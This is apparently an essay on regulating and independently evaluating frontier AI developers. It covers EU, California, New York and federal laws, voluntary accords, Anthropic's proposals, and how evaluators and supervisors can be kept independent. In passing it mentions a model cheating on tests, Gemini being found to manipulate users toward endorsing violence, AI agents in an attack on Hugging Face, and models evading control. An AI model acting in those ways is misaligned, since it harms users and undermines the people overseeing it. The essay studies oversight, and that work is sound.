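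Wills lists several drawbacks of giving supervisors discretion. Officials may make arbitrary or biased decisions, and companies may not know what they must do to comply. Excessive caution could block useful products. The supervisors' files would attract hackers, and companies can pay experts far more than the state can. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the article behind the post, therefore argues that governments should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could succeed. The article concludes that frontier AI meets all three conditions. Its claim that no other kind of regulation would work is hard to establish, because governments have little experience of the alternatives, such as mandatory audits of AI companies against a published standard.

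Bennett builds on Wills's work in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*. He wants officials to have extensive rights to information, monitor each company continuously, and come to know it well, because periodic inspections and standard reports cannot keep up with a complex, fast-moving industry. He considers it optional for them to have desks in the company's offices, like the resident inspectors of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Long familiarity with a company could be particularly useful against misuse of power, because someone who knows how it normally divides up its computing power is more likely to notice when a large share goes to a project that nobody can explain.

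### The laws in force

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has powers close to those Wills describes. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can demand documents and information. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model's source code if necessary. It can then require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

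The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". By default, this class includes any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). The Act defines systemic risk to cover harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, which is broad enough to include an attempt to seize power. But companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A company could assess all four without examining who directs its models.

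The Act's rules for these models also depend on a company placing them on the European market. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, exempts a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that used its most capable model only internally could argue that the AI Office had no right to examine it.

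California's SB 53 covers AI developers' internal use of their own models. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is a small sum for companies of this size.

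SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make weapons of mass destruction, evades its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A bloodless seizure of power would not count. If a person directed AI systems to carry out an attack, that might not count either, because the person would be overseeing them.

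New York's RAISE Act will apply similar rules from January 2027 and require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will do this work. The department already supervises banks, so its officials know the method that Wills recommends, but the law relies mainly on documents and incident reports. Anthropic supported both state laws and an Illinois bill, SB 315. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes all three as transparency bills.

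Companies can satisfy a transparency law with a document written for that purpose. OpenAI's legal framework omits some of the commitments in its safety procedure. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53, alongside its existing safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. He supports mandatory risk reports but thinks any large developer could game them, and that outsiders could at best notice. His point strengthens the case for letting someone outside the company see the records behind the reports.

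California's AB 1405, as introduced by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, as introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney the same year, would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would have a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. Registration would let the public see who the auditors are, and the legal defence would give companies a reason to hire them, but neither bill would require auditors to examine who commands the AI.

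Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models with the companies' consent. The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Such bodies can give a government its own experts and some early knowledge of what new models can do. Both focus on security, especially cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and the British institute also studies how people might lose control of AI. Concentration of power is not one of their main subjects.

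| Law or body | Who is covered | Who examines | What they may demand | What they may stop | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office (binding) | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; extra duties for systemic risk | Commission officials and experts they appoint | Documents, information, access to models and source code | Supply of a model in the EU | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
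| California SB 53 (binding) | Developers above 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces | Safety framework, incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | No approval needed before release | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (binding) | Large developers above 10^26 operations | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general enforces | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No approval needed before release | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
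| UK AI Security Institute (voluntary) | Companies that agree to take part | Government researchers | Only what companies agree to share | Nothing | None | November 2023, under an earlier name |
| US CAISI (voluntary) | Companies that agree to take part | Government researchers | Only what companies agree to share | Nothing | None | June 2025, under its present name |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Six companies that signed | Internal teams, outside auditors or evaluators, board committees | Assessments of each company's controls and monitoring | No government power to stop a model | None | September 2026 |

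### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, particularly for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team must check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator must also assess it. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and must ensure that the company fixes any problems.

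The government has no part in these checks. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a common testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they will help write the standards auditors judge them by. Nobody can fine a signatory that stops taking part. Still, the promise may have some effect, since OpenAI tied its November agreements with evaluators to the accord.

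The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length. The accord starts from the principle that companies need controls to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended". A model built to obey one executive could pass an audit based on that principle. The dangers the accord names are all things a model might do or help someone do, and none concerns who instructs the model.

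On the same day, an executive order directed the federal government to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. The definition could matter if Congress later used it to decide which companies a law covers. The accord's signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn its steps into laws or regulations as the technology develops.

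### The FRONTIER Act and the new Congress

The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would make some of these practices compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It mainly addresses risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

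Section 9(b) of the original bill would also have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those three areas. A state that found the federal audits too weak could not have required stronger ones. The bill made exceptions for generally applicable laws, rules for organisations that deploy or use AI, protections for minors, and the states' own purchasing, so a state could still have refused to buy from a company that would not open its records.

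Trahan published an outline of a different approach on 19 November. Federal law would set a minimum standard, overriding weaker state laws but not those that protect the public better. At the end of November she had not released the full text. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. It may not be obvious which law is more protective if, for example, a state requires fewer audits than the federal law but gives its auditors access to more records.

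The revised bill would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). These requirements come closer to addressing concentrated power than most existing law does, because auditors of automated research might learn who directs the AI systems that carry it out. Whether auditors could ask about this would depend on the bill's wording, which nobody outside Trahan's circle had yet seen.

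Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The House will be friendlier to her from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A veto would be harder to overcome, and Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that Congress passes (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats might need 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

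Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may cooperate. Congress had moved slowly until then. House committees approved 11 AI bills in summer 2026, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Some members of Congress are trying to learn more about incidents in the meantime. Lau and colleagues describe a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen House members from both parties. When an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, the caucus plans to consult its contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services, assess the cause and advise Congress. The caucus could respond faster than a formal inquiry, but it would depend on what those contacts chose to tell it, whereas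 a congressional committee can issue subpoenas.

### Proposals for a power to block models

Anthropic argued in June 2026 that the US government needed more authority than existing law gave it to stop dangerous models. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, compared AI models with cars, aircraft and drugs, which must pass safety tests. If a model failed, its release "should be blocked or reversed" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Until then the company had mainly supported transparency laws. It changed its position after its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

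Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. They would have to publish a safety framework, test their models, publish a summary of the results, and protect the models from theft by outsiders or insiders. A government agency could block or deter a deployment that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

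The Decoder reports that companies would publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the agency about serious security incidents within 15 days. Within six months of the rules taking effect, each would also have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. To stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggested a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies.

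Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion article hostile to Anthropic, includes the complaint that the company's lobbyists circulated sample legislation with the same threshold of 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of what the largest current models need. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher. But the June plan's conditions on revenue and research spending would exempt small companies whatever the computing threshold. Anthropic also proposed reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually replacing computing power with a measure of capability, because dangerous models will probably take less computing power to train in future.

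Anthropic's framework lists four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, cyber attack, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. It does not list concentration of power. In an accompanying essay, Amodei discussed abuse of AI by the state and called for a ban on the domestic use of autonomous weapons and tighter limits on mass surveillance. These rules would apply to governments and would not give an evaluator inside an AI company any reason to examine how its executives use its models.

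On 30 November, Amodei (2026) extended the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A company would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. According to Stanton, officials could then block internal training and use, as well as commercial releases, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A "well-defined administrative process" would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions.

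With the extension to internal use, officials would at least know that an unreleased model existed. If the law required the risk assessment to state who would use the model and for what purpose, officials could also see when access was unusually narrow. Amodei did not ask for this. The tests would cover risks in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, along with "other key national security risks". That last phrase might cover a company's plan to overpower the state, but it fits less well when the danger comes from the head of the government doing the testing.

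He also wants the law to require every frontier company to have embedded evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators could be government officials or members of private organisations licensed by the government. According to Hot Air's summary, he cites bank supervision as the model, as Wills does. Today Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and negotiate the terms. Under a licensing law, the state would decide who was qualified and could set a minimum level of access.

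The essay adds a waiting period before a much more capable model may help develop its successors. Finally, it proposes letting an agency set capability thresholds and safety requirements for each. The agency could stop the training or deployment of any model that passed a threshold without meeting the requirements, even if the model posed no imminent danger. Amodei names CAISI as a possible agency. CAISI now tests models by agreement, so Congress would have to give it a regulator's legal powers and the staff to use them.

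Like Trahan, Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also thinks a company that follows every safety rule should still be liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but doubts that testing and audits will have much effect. The large developers already test their models and let outsiders test them, and he asks Anthropic to explain what would ensure that a failed test has consequences.

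Anthropic's lobbying is a more specific reason for doubt. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI praises the essay but says the company has supported only one federal bill. The bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden certain state AI laws and let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei's new proposal explicitly rejects such a narrow power. He has promised to make passing the five elements one of his top priorities as chief executive. Bullock would like Congress to write the strong version and see whether Anthropic supports it.

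Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, object to judging models case by case. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine reliably how dangerous a model might become, so approval could give companies official backing to continue dangerous work. This is a serious problem for tests of what a model may do in future. It matters less for checks on who has access to a model and who can change its instructions, because officials could make those checks using a company's records if they had the right to see them.

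Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a ban instead. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive regulation. A ban would leave officials less discretion than Amodei's plan, but they would still have to decide which systems it covered, and they would need inspectors inside the companies to find out whether anyone was building a banned system.

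## Keeping overseers independent and accountable

A company can weaken an inspector if it controls her contract, her access or her chances of a future job. Legal powers would help her resist the company, but whoever appoints her could then use those powers for their own ends. Overseers with enough power to do the job therefore need oversight themselves.

### How evaluators become dependent

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she asked what they were not saying in order to keep their access and contracts. Even an unpaid evaluator can feel this pressure, because a company can end the work by withholding its next model.

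Payment adds to the pressure, especially when the evaluator also sells the company other services. Arthur Andersen audited the accounts of Enron, an American energy company, while earning millions of dollars in consulting fees from it. When signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them to avoid upsetting a valuable client, according to Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Enron's collapse destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit.

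According to Koivula and Tlaie's summary, studies of financial auditing show that such incentives systematically push findings towards what management wants, even without outright fraud. Financial auditors work to detailed standards, so another accountant can check their conclusions. But AI evaluators have few agreed standards, which probably makes a biased judgement harder to spot.

A company that chooses its own evaluator can look for a lenient one. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She wants evaluators to share their results so others can judge the quality of their work.

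Koivula and Tlaie describe several other kinds of dependence. Many people who can assess AI models have worked for AI companies and may still hold shares they cannot yet sell. A harsh finding could then reduce the assessor's own wealth by lowering the value of those shares, or of a bonus linked to the company's financial performance. An assessor may also hope to work for the company later, as regulators sometimes join businesses they used to regulate. A small organisation with only one regular client may not survive losing it.

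All these pressures are likely to be strongest when an evaluator asks about the company's leaders. A finding that a model cheats on tests embarrasses the company, but its engineers can try to fix the model. An evaluator who finds that the chief executive reserves a powerful model for a few associates is accusing someone who can probably end her contract.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions

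The researchers who called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators on 18 September set out their terms in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. All signed in a personal capacity. They want every frontier AI company to admit embedded evaluators on at least these terms:

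1. Evaluators control what they write, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. No frontier AI company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or gives them any reward that depends on their findings.
2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and encourages them to explain where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, their findings, the access they had and the broader terms of the work. They can speak promptly and freely to the company's board. The company may remove material from a publication only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only through a process with a time limit.
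4. Companies do not punish evaluators, through lawsuits or otherwise, for using reasonable methods or reaching unflattering conclusions. Evaluators can be confident that their funding will continue in such cases.
5. Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with relevant staff. Companies may make exceptions for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

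Several signatories lead or work for evaluation organisations, including Transluce, METR and FAR.AI, which might benefit from rules that kept large consulting companies out of the market. But each condition also addresses a pressure that evaluators face or that auditors have faced.

Evaluators may have to accept less than they ask for. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter, but two months later Transluce agreed to work at OpenAI with documents and interviewees approved in advance by OpenAI, which was not legally required to offer more.

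The letter covers companies' "training, deployment, oversight, operational, and safeguard practices", which is broad enough to include who commands the models, although the signatories do not mention this. The fifth condition could even hinder an evaluator who wanted to look into it, because it measures her access against that of employees with comparable duties. If no employee has the job of checking how the chief executive uses AI, the evaluator has no comparable access to demand.

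### Accenture's business with Anthropic

Neither company's announcement gives the amount Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, puts the payment at $1 billion over five years, but the companies' statements do not support this. Each company expects to invest at least that much itself, in AI safety according to Accenture and in capacity for embedded evaluation according to Anthropic.

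Accenture does not depend on Anthropic's fee. Even if Anthropic spent its whole $1 billion on Accenture's services, the payments would average $200 million a year, about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's roughly $70 billion revenue in its 2025 financial year. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, also tests models for other leading AI companies.

The conflict of interest comes from Accenture's other business with Anthropic. Since December 2025 the two companies have run a joint business group built around Claude. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that no organisation has a larger deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than Accenture. Accenture also helps many of its roughly 9,000 clients adopt AI. If its evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe, they could damage a service that Accenture sells. Andersen had a similar reason to protect Enron,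 although its consulting fees came from Enron itself, while much of Accenture's money would come from clients who use Claude.

This relationship fails the first condition, which rules out other significant business with the company. Accenture could reduce the conflict by separating Faculty's evaluators from its sales staff. But Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, is also Accenture's chief technology officer, so the separation would not extend to top management.

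Anthropic comes closer to the other conditions. It plans to admit more evaluators and promises access comparable to an employee's, though the letter's signatories want a senior employee's access. The protection against retaliation is weaker because Anthropic could stop paying. Anthropic concedes that this funding is unsatisfactory. According to The Straits Times, it chose the arrangement because the work is urgent and important, but thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

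### METR's refusal of company money

METR takes no money from AI companies. In *Quick takes*, its founder, Beth Barnes, linked this policy to METR's job of independently assessing companies' claims about the safety of their models. According to *Why donate?*, METR also cannot accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct.

METR does receive access to models and large quantities of free tokens from AI companies. Tokens are the units in which the companies measure and sell the use of their models. METR uses both for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Replacing the tokens would cost money, and losing access to unreleased models would stop some of its work.

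According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, and METR approved the final text. Refusing payment therefore did not fully protect METR's independence, because the company could still influence the wording. METR disclosed this arrangement, as the third condition requires, and made clear that the summary covered the model's ability to speed up AI research and did not assess its alignment.

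In August 2026 METR announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months. This is a large sum for a nonprofit, but small compared with the resources of the companies METR examines. Anthropic, which raised money at a valuation of $965 billion in May, is expected to invest an average of $200 million a year in evaluation, nearly three times METR's new commitments. METR may also have to make those commitments last longer than a year.

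METR needs much of this money for salaries. Barnes explained that METR must understand the latest safety research to assess companies' increasingly complex arguments, so it has to compete with them for staff. In November 2026, METR's website listed about 25 technical staff, while Accenture has about 799,000 employees. In his newsletter post *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) says it is not. He thinks METR has too few people and is too close to Anthropic, and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. More donations could solve only the staffing problem.

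### Who else could pay

The table compares five ways of funding outside oversight.

| Source of money | Who would normally choose the evaluator | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from the company | The company | Work can start quickly | The evaluator may lose a client by reporting bad news |
| Voluntary pooled fund | The fund's managers | No single company pays its own evaluator | Companies can leave or put pressure on the managers |
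| Compulsory levy | A public body or a fund set up by law | Companies cannot withdraw their money | It needs legislation, and governments may influence the choice |
| Philanthropy | Evaluators and their donors | The evaluator can refuse company money | Donors may lose interest or hold shares in AI companies |
| State budget | Government officials | Officials can fund work that the companies dislike | A government can cut the budget or protect its own projects |

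Koivula and Tlaie favour paying assessors from a pooled fund. They suggest that each leading company could contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. By their July 2025 figures, this would be $10 million to $50 million per company, about what large American companies pay for a financial audit. An independent nonprofit would manage the fund, set the criteria for assessors, and choose and pay them. Assessors would also have a protected channel for reporting interference, and the fund's rules would include sanctions against companies that retaliated.

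The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding. The companies would therefore have considerable early influence, and nothing would stop them from leaving if an assessor upset them. A legislature could prevent this by making the contribution a compulsory levy. A percentage levy would also fall more lightly on small developers than a flat fee.

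Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to move to another company after a set period. Rotation prevents assessors from forming a comfortable relationship with a company, but it also removes the long familiarity that helps them notice misuse of power. One solution would be to stagger the rotations so that someone who has known the company for a long time always remains.

Philanthropy already pays for some work that governments have made themselves responsible for. Founders Pledge, which directs money to charities, says the EU AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce the safety standards it oversees. Its grants include $500,000 for FAR.AI, which is developing evaluations of manipulation for the office to use. With outside funding, FAR.AI had earlier found that Google's Gemini model would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence while refusing a direct request to do so. In response, Google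 built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance rate on such topics by more than 50 percentage points.

But donors' wealth can depend on the companies being examined. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, funds Redwood Research, one of the nonprofits that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Stan (2026) puts the grant at $36 million in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* and reports that the next wave of such money, as much as $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies going public. A damaging report just before either company goes public could reduce the money available for future investigations.

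None of these funding models guarantees an evaluator access to a company's records. A law could require companies to provide it, but Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says companies often do only the minimum when an assessment is legally required. He and his colleagues recommend that audits examine incentives inside AI companies as well as the technology. Such an audit might reveal, for example, that promotion depends on loyalty to one executive.

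California has begun with an easier step. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws that create a registry of evaluators and set standards for the organisations that employ them, but the registry does not change who pays the evaluators.

### Shared funders and friends

METR's critics argue that its money comes indirectly from Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a post by the writer Kevin Bass, who traced METR's funding to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Bass claims that Anthropic's rising value enriches charities associated with Moskovitz, that these charities support METR, and that METR gives Anthropic suspiciously good reviews. Protos did not check his claims.

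Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and Forbes valued it at about $500 million that November. Forbes later estimated that the stake could be as much as 0.8 per cent of the company, which would be worth over $7 billion at the May 2026 valuation.

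Moskovitz replied that the couple's foundation holds all the shares and that they bring him no personal benefit. Tuna said the couple had moved the stake partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". This is a good answer to the charge of personal enrichment, but an institutional interest remains, because their charities will have more to give away if Anthropic prospers.

The American Conservative also claims that Open Philanthropy funds METR, but the evidence for this is much weaker. METR's list of supporters names neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. The list includes pooled funds and ends with "many others", so it doesn't rule out indirect support. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, disputes that the Anthropic shares went to his organisation.

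METR's list names the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought METR donations. The fund's main donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, led a 2021 investment round in Anthropic. METR's policy excludes donations from the companies' employees but not from their investors.

The charge also involves family ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister. He has publicly disclosed the marriage. It connects Anthropic with Coefficient Giving's past leadership, but has little bearing on METR unless Coefficient Giving supports METR.

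METR's staff have closer ties to the industry. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR began as a team in the Alignment Research Center, led by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. Barnes had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before she joined to run the team, which became independent in 2023. Other staff have worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. METR has disclosed that some of its people have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with staff from those companies.

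Gyges compares this with the independence rules for accountants, who generally have a conflict if they have lived with or dated the people they audit. He thinks such rules might require METR to withdraw from examining Anthropic. METR replies that it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its assessments. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has also questioned METR's independence, and METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

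Banning everyone with industry experience would leave very few people who could understand the work. METR could more easily move to separate offices and keep staff off assessments of companies where they have close friends or partners. It could also publish who recused themselves from each assessment.

*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the advocacy group Foundation for Freedom Online, makes the more political charge that AI evaluators are a partisan class posing as neutral experts, and compares them with the people who worked against online disinformation. It objects that METR's chief executive has favoured open borders and that METR collaborates with RAND, a research organisation that receives more than half its money from the US federal government. Neither the chief executive's view on immigration nor RAND's federal funding gives METR a stake in an AI company such as Anthropic. But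 if the charge spreads, politicians who think an evaluator belongs to the other side may ignore a correct warning.

People who share a background may also overlook the same dangers. METR says its purpose is to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. If a company admitted several evaluators with this speciality, it could meet the letter's demand for more than one organisation without anyone checking whom the agents obey.

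### Could audits create a cartel?

The American Conservative warns that Amodei's plan for slower development and embedded evaluators would protect Anthropic and the other large companies, because new developers would struggle with the cost of regulation. The large companies now spend heavily to avoid falling behind, but under the plan they could invest less without worrying that a more ambitious competitor would overtake them.

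The article compares AI companies to American railways, which lobbied for laws requiring them to publish their prices. Once prices were public, no railway could secretly offer discounts. Evaluators who check that every AI company keeps to an agreed pace could similarly help the companies enforce an agreement that suits them. This mechanism is plausible because whatever makes a promise to slow down credible also makes it harder for one company to break that promise. Amodei has also asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies can discuss safety.

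Checking a company's safety practices is different from companies agreeing on how fast to develop AI. A government could require audits without letting companies coordinate. Evaluators would be less useful to a cartel if they reported to officials and the public and did not share one company's plans with another. Competition officials could attend any safety talks allowed under an antitrust exemption.

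Thresholds would spare small companies most of the cost. In reply, the article cites Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, who also exempted small firms when he proposed government-backed trade associations during the Great Depression. His plan covered firms with at least 50 employees and, according to the article, aimed to keep prices high. A proposal can therefore exempt small firms and still be harmful, because the companies most likely to challenge the leaders are those about to cross the threshold. Duties that increase gradually, along with public money for a company's first audits, would make crossing it easier.

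Anyone can download and run an open-source model, and its developer cannot recall those copies. Open-source developers may therefore be unable to follow a rule that assumes a company can withdraw its product. The article suggests that open-source models may be the real target of Amodei's proposals, but its only evidence is that Anthropic would benefit.

The attack on Hugging Face is a good example of why open-source models matter. The company's staff used one, GLM, to analyse what the agents had done, because the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked questions about cybersecurity. Victims of other attacks might also need a model that the attacker's company does not control. Audit rules that drove such models off the market would make exclusive access to AI more likely.

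### Supervisors who serve a ruler

Government supervisors may be better able than embedded evaluators to resist a company, but they can be less able to resist whoever appointed them. Wills writes in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* that supervisors have real power and sometimes little accountability, though they often use this power effectively.

A president could abuse this discretion without breaking a rule. He might appoint an ally as supervisor who delays one company's model for further tests and quickly approves a friendlier company's model. The supervisor could also pass on what he learned about the companies' most advanced systems, or hint that approval would come sooner if a company gave the government a version that obeyed the president's office. The president might sincerely believe that a loyal supervisor was the best protection against a coup by the companies.

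A narrow mandate would limit what the supervisor can demand. If the law lets the supervisor act only on specified catastrophic risks, a company can object to questions about its political donations or its moderation of users' speech. But too narrow a mandate would prevent the supervisor from examining concentrated power at all. The law would have to name the relevant evidence, such as records of who can use and instruct the strongest models, and apply the same questions to government projects.

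Favouritism is easier to prove when supervisors must give their reasons in writing. A supervisor who delays a model would have to state the evidence that worried them and the legal power they were using. Another company in the same position could then ask why it had been treated differently. Some evidence, such as a method of attack that the model discovered, will be too sensitive to publish. The supervisor could then publish a short explanation and give the full version to a court or a legislative committee.

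An appeal lets somebody outside the supervisor's office examine the supervisor's reasons for an order. The judges need access to confidential evidence and to technical advisers who work for neither side. They also need to act quickly, because a company could lose its position during a delay of several months even if it eventually won. Legislators must decide whether an order stays in force during the appeal. Keeping it in force lets a corrupt supervisor continue to do harm, but suspending it can leave a dangerous model in use until the case ends. A reasonable compromise would keep the order in force for a few weeks and then require a judge's consent to extend it.

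A **fixed term** protects a supervisor from dismissal over an unwelcome finding if the head of government can remove him only for serious misconduct. If the term is longer than the head of government's, a new leader cannot immediately install his own supervisor. But a loyalist would have the same protection after the leader who appointed him left office. Requiring the legislature to confirm supervisors would make it harder to appoint a loyalist, and banning supervisors from working for AI companies for some years after their term would reduce the temptation to please a future employer.

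Several overseers would be harder to control than one. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. Different people should appoint and fund the overseers, or power would not really be divided. A government-appointed official, an auditor paid by an independent fund, and an evaluator who reports to the legislature would have different reasons to speak up, and a plotter would have to deal with all three. But they might duplicate each other's work, or each assume that another was watching. The law could give them all the right to see the central records and make one responsible for each regular inspection.

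**Legislative review** is meant to catch an AI supervisor who follows the procedures but misuses them. A committee drawn from all the main parties could receive his confidential reports, question him and his junior staff, and compare how he treated different companies. Congress could also make his powers expire after a few years unless it voted to renew them. These checks will be weak if the president's party controls the legislature and its members don't want to find out about abuses. The committee's rules should let minority-party members call witnesses and read the files without the majority's permission.

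## Testing a company's safety claims

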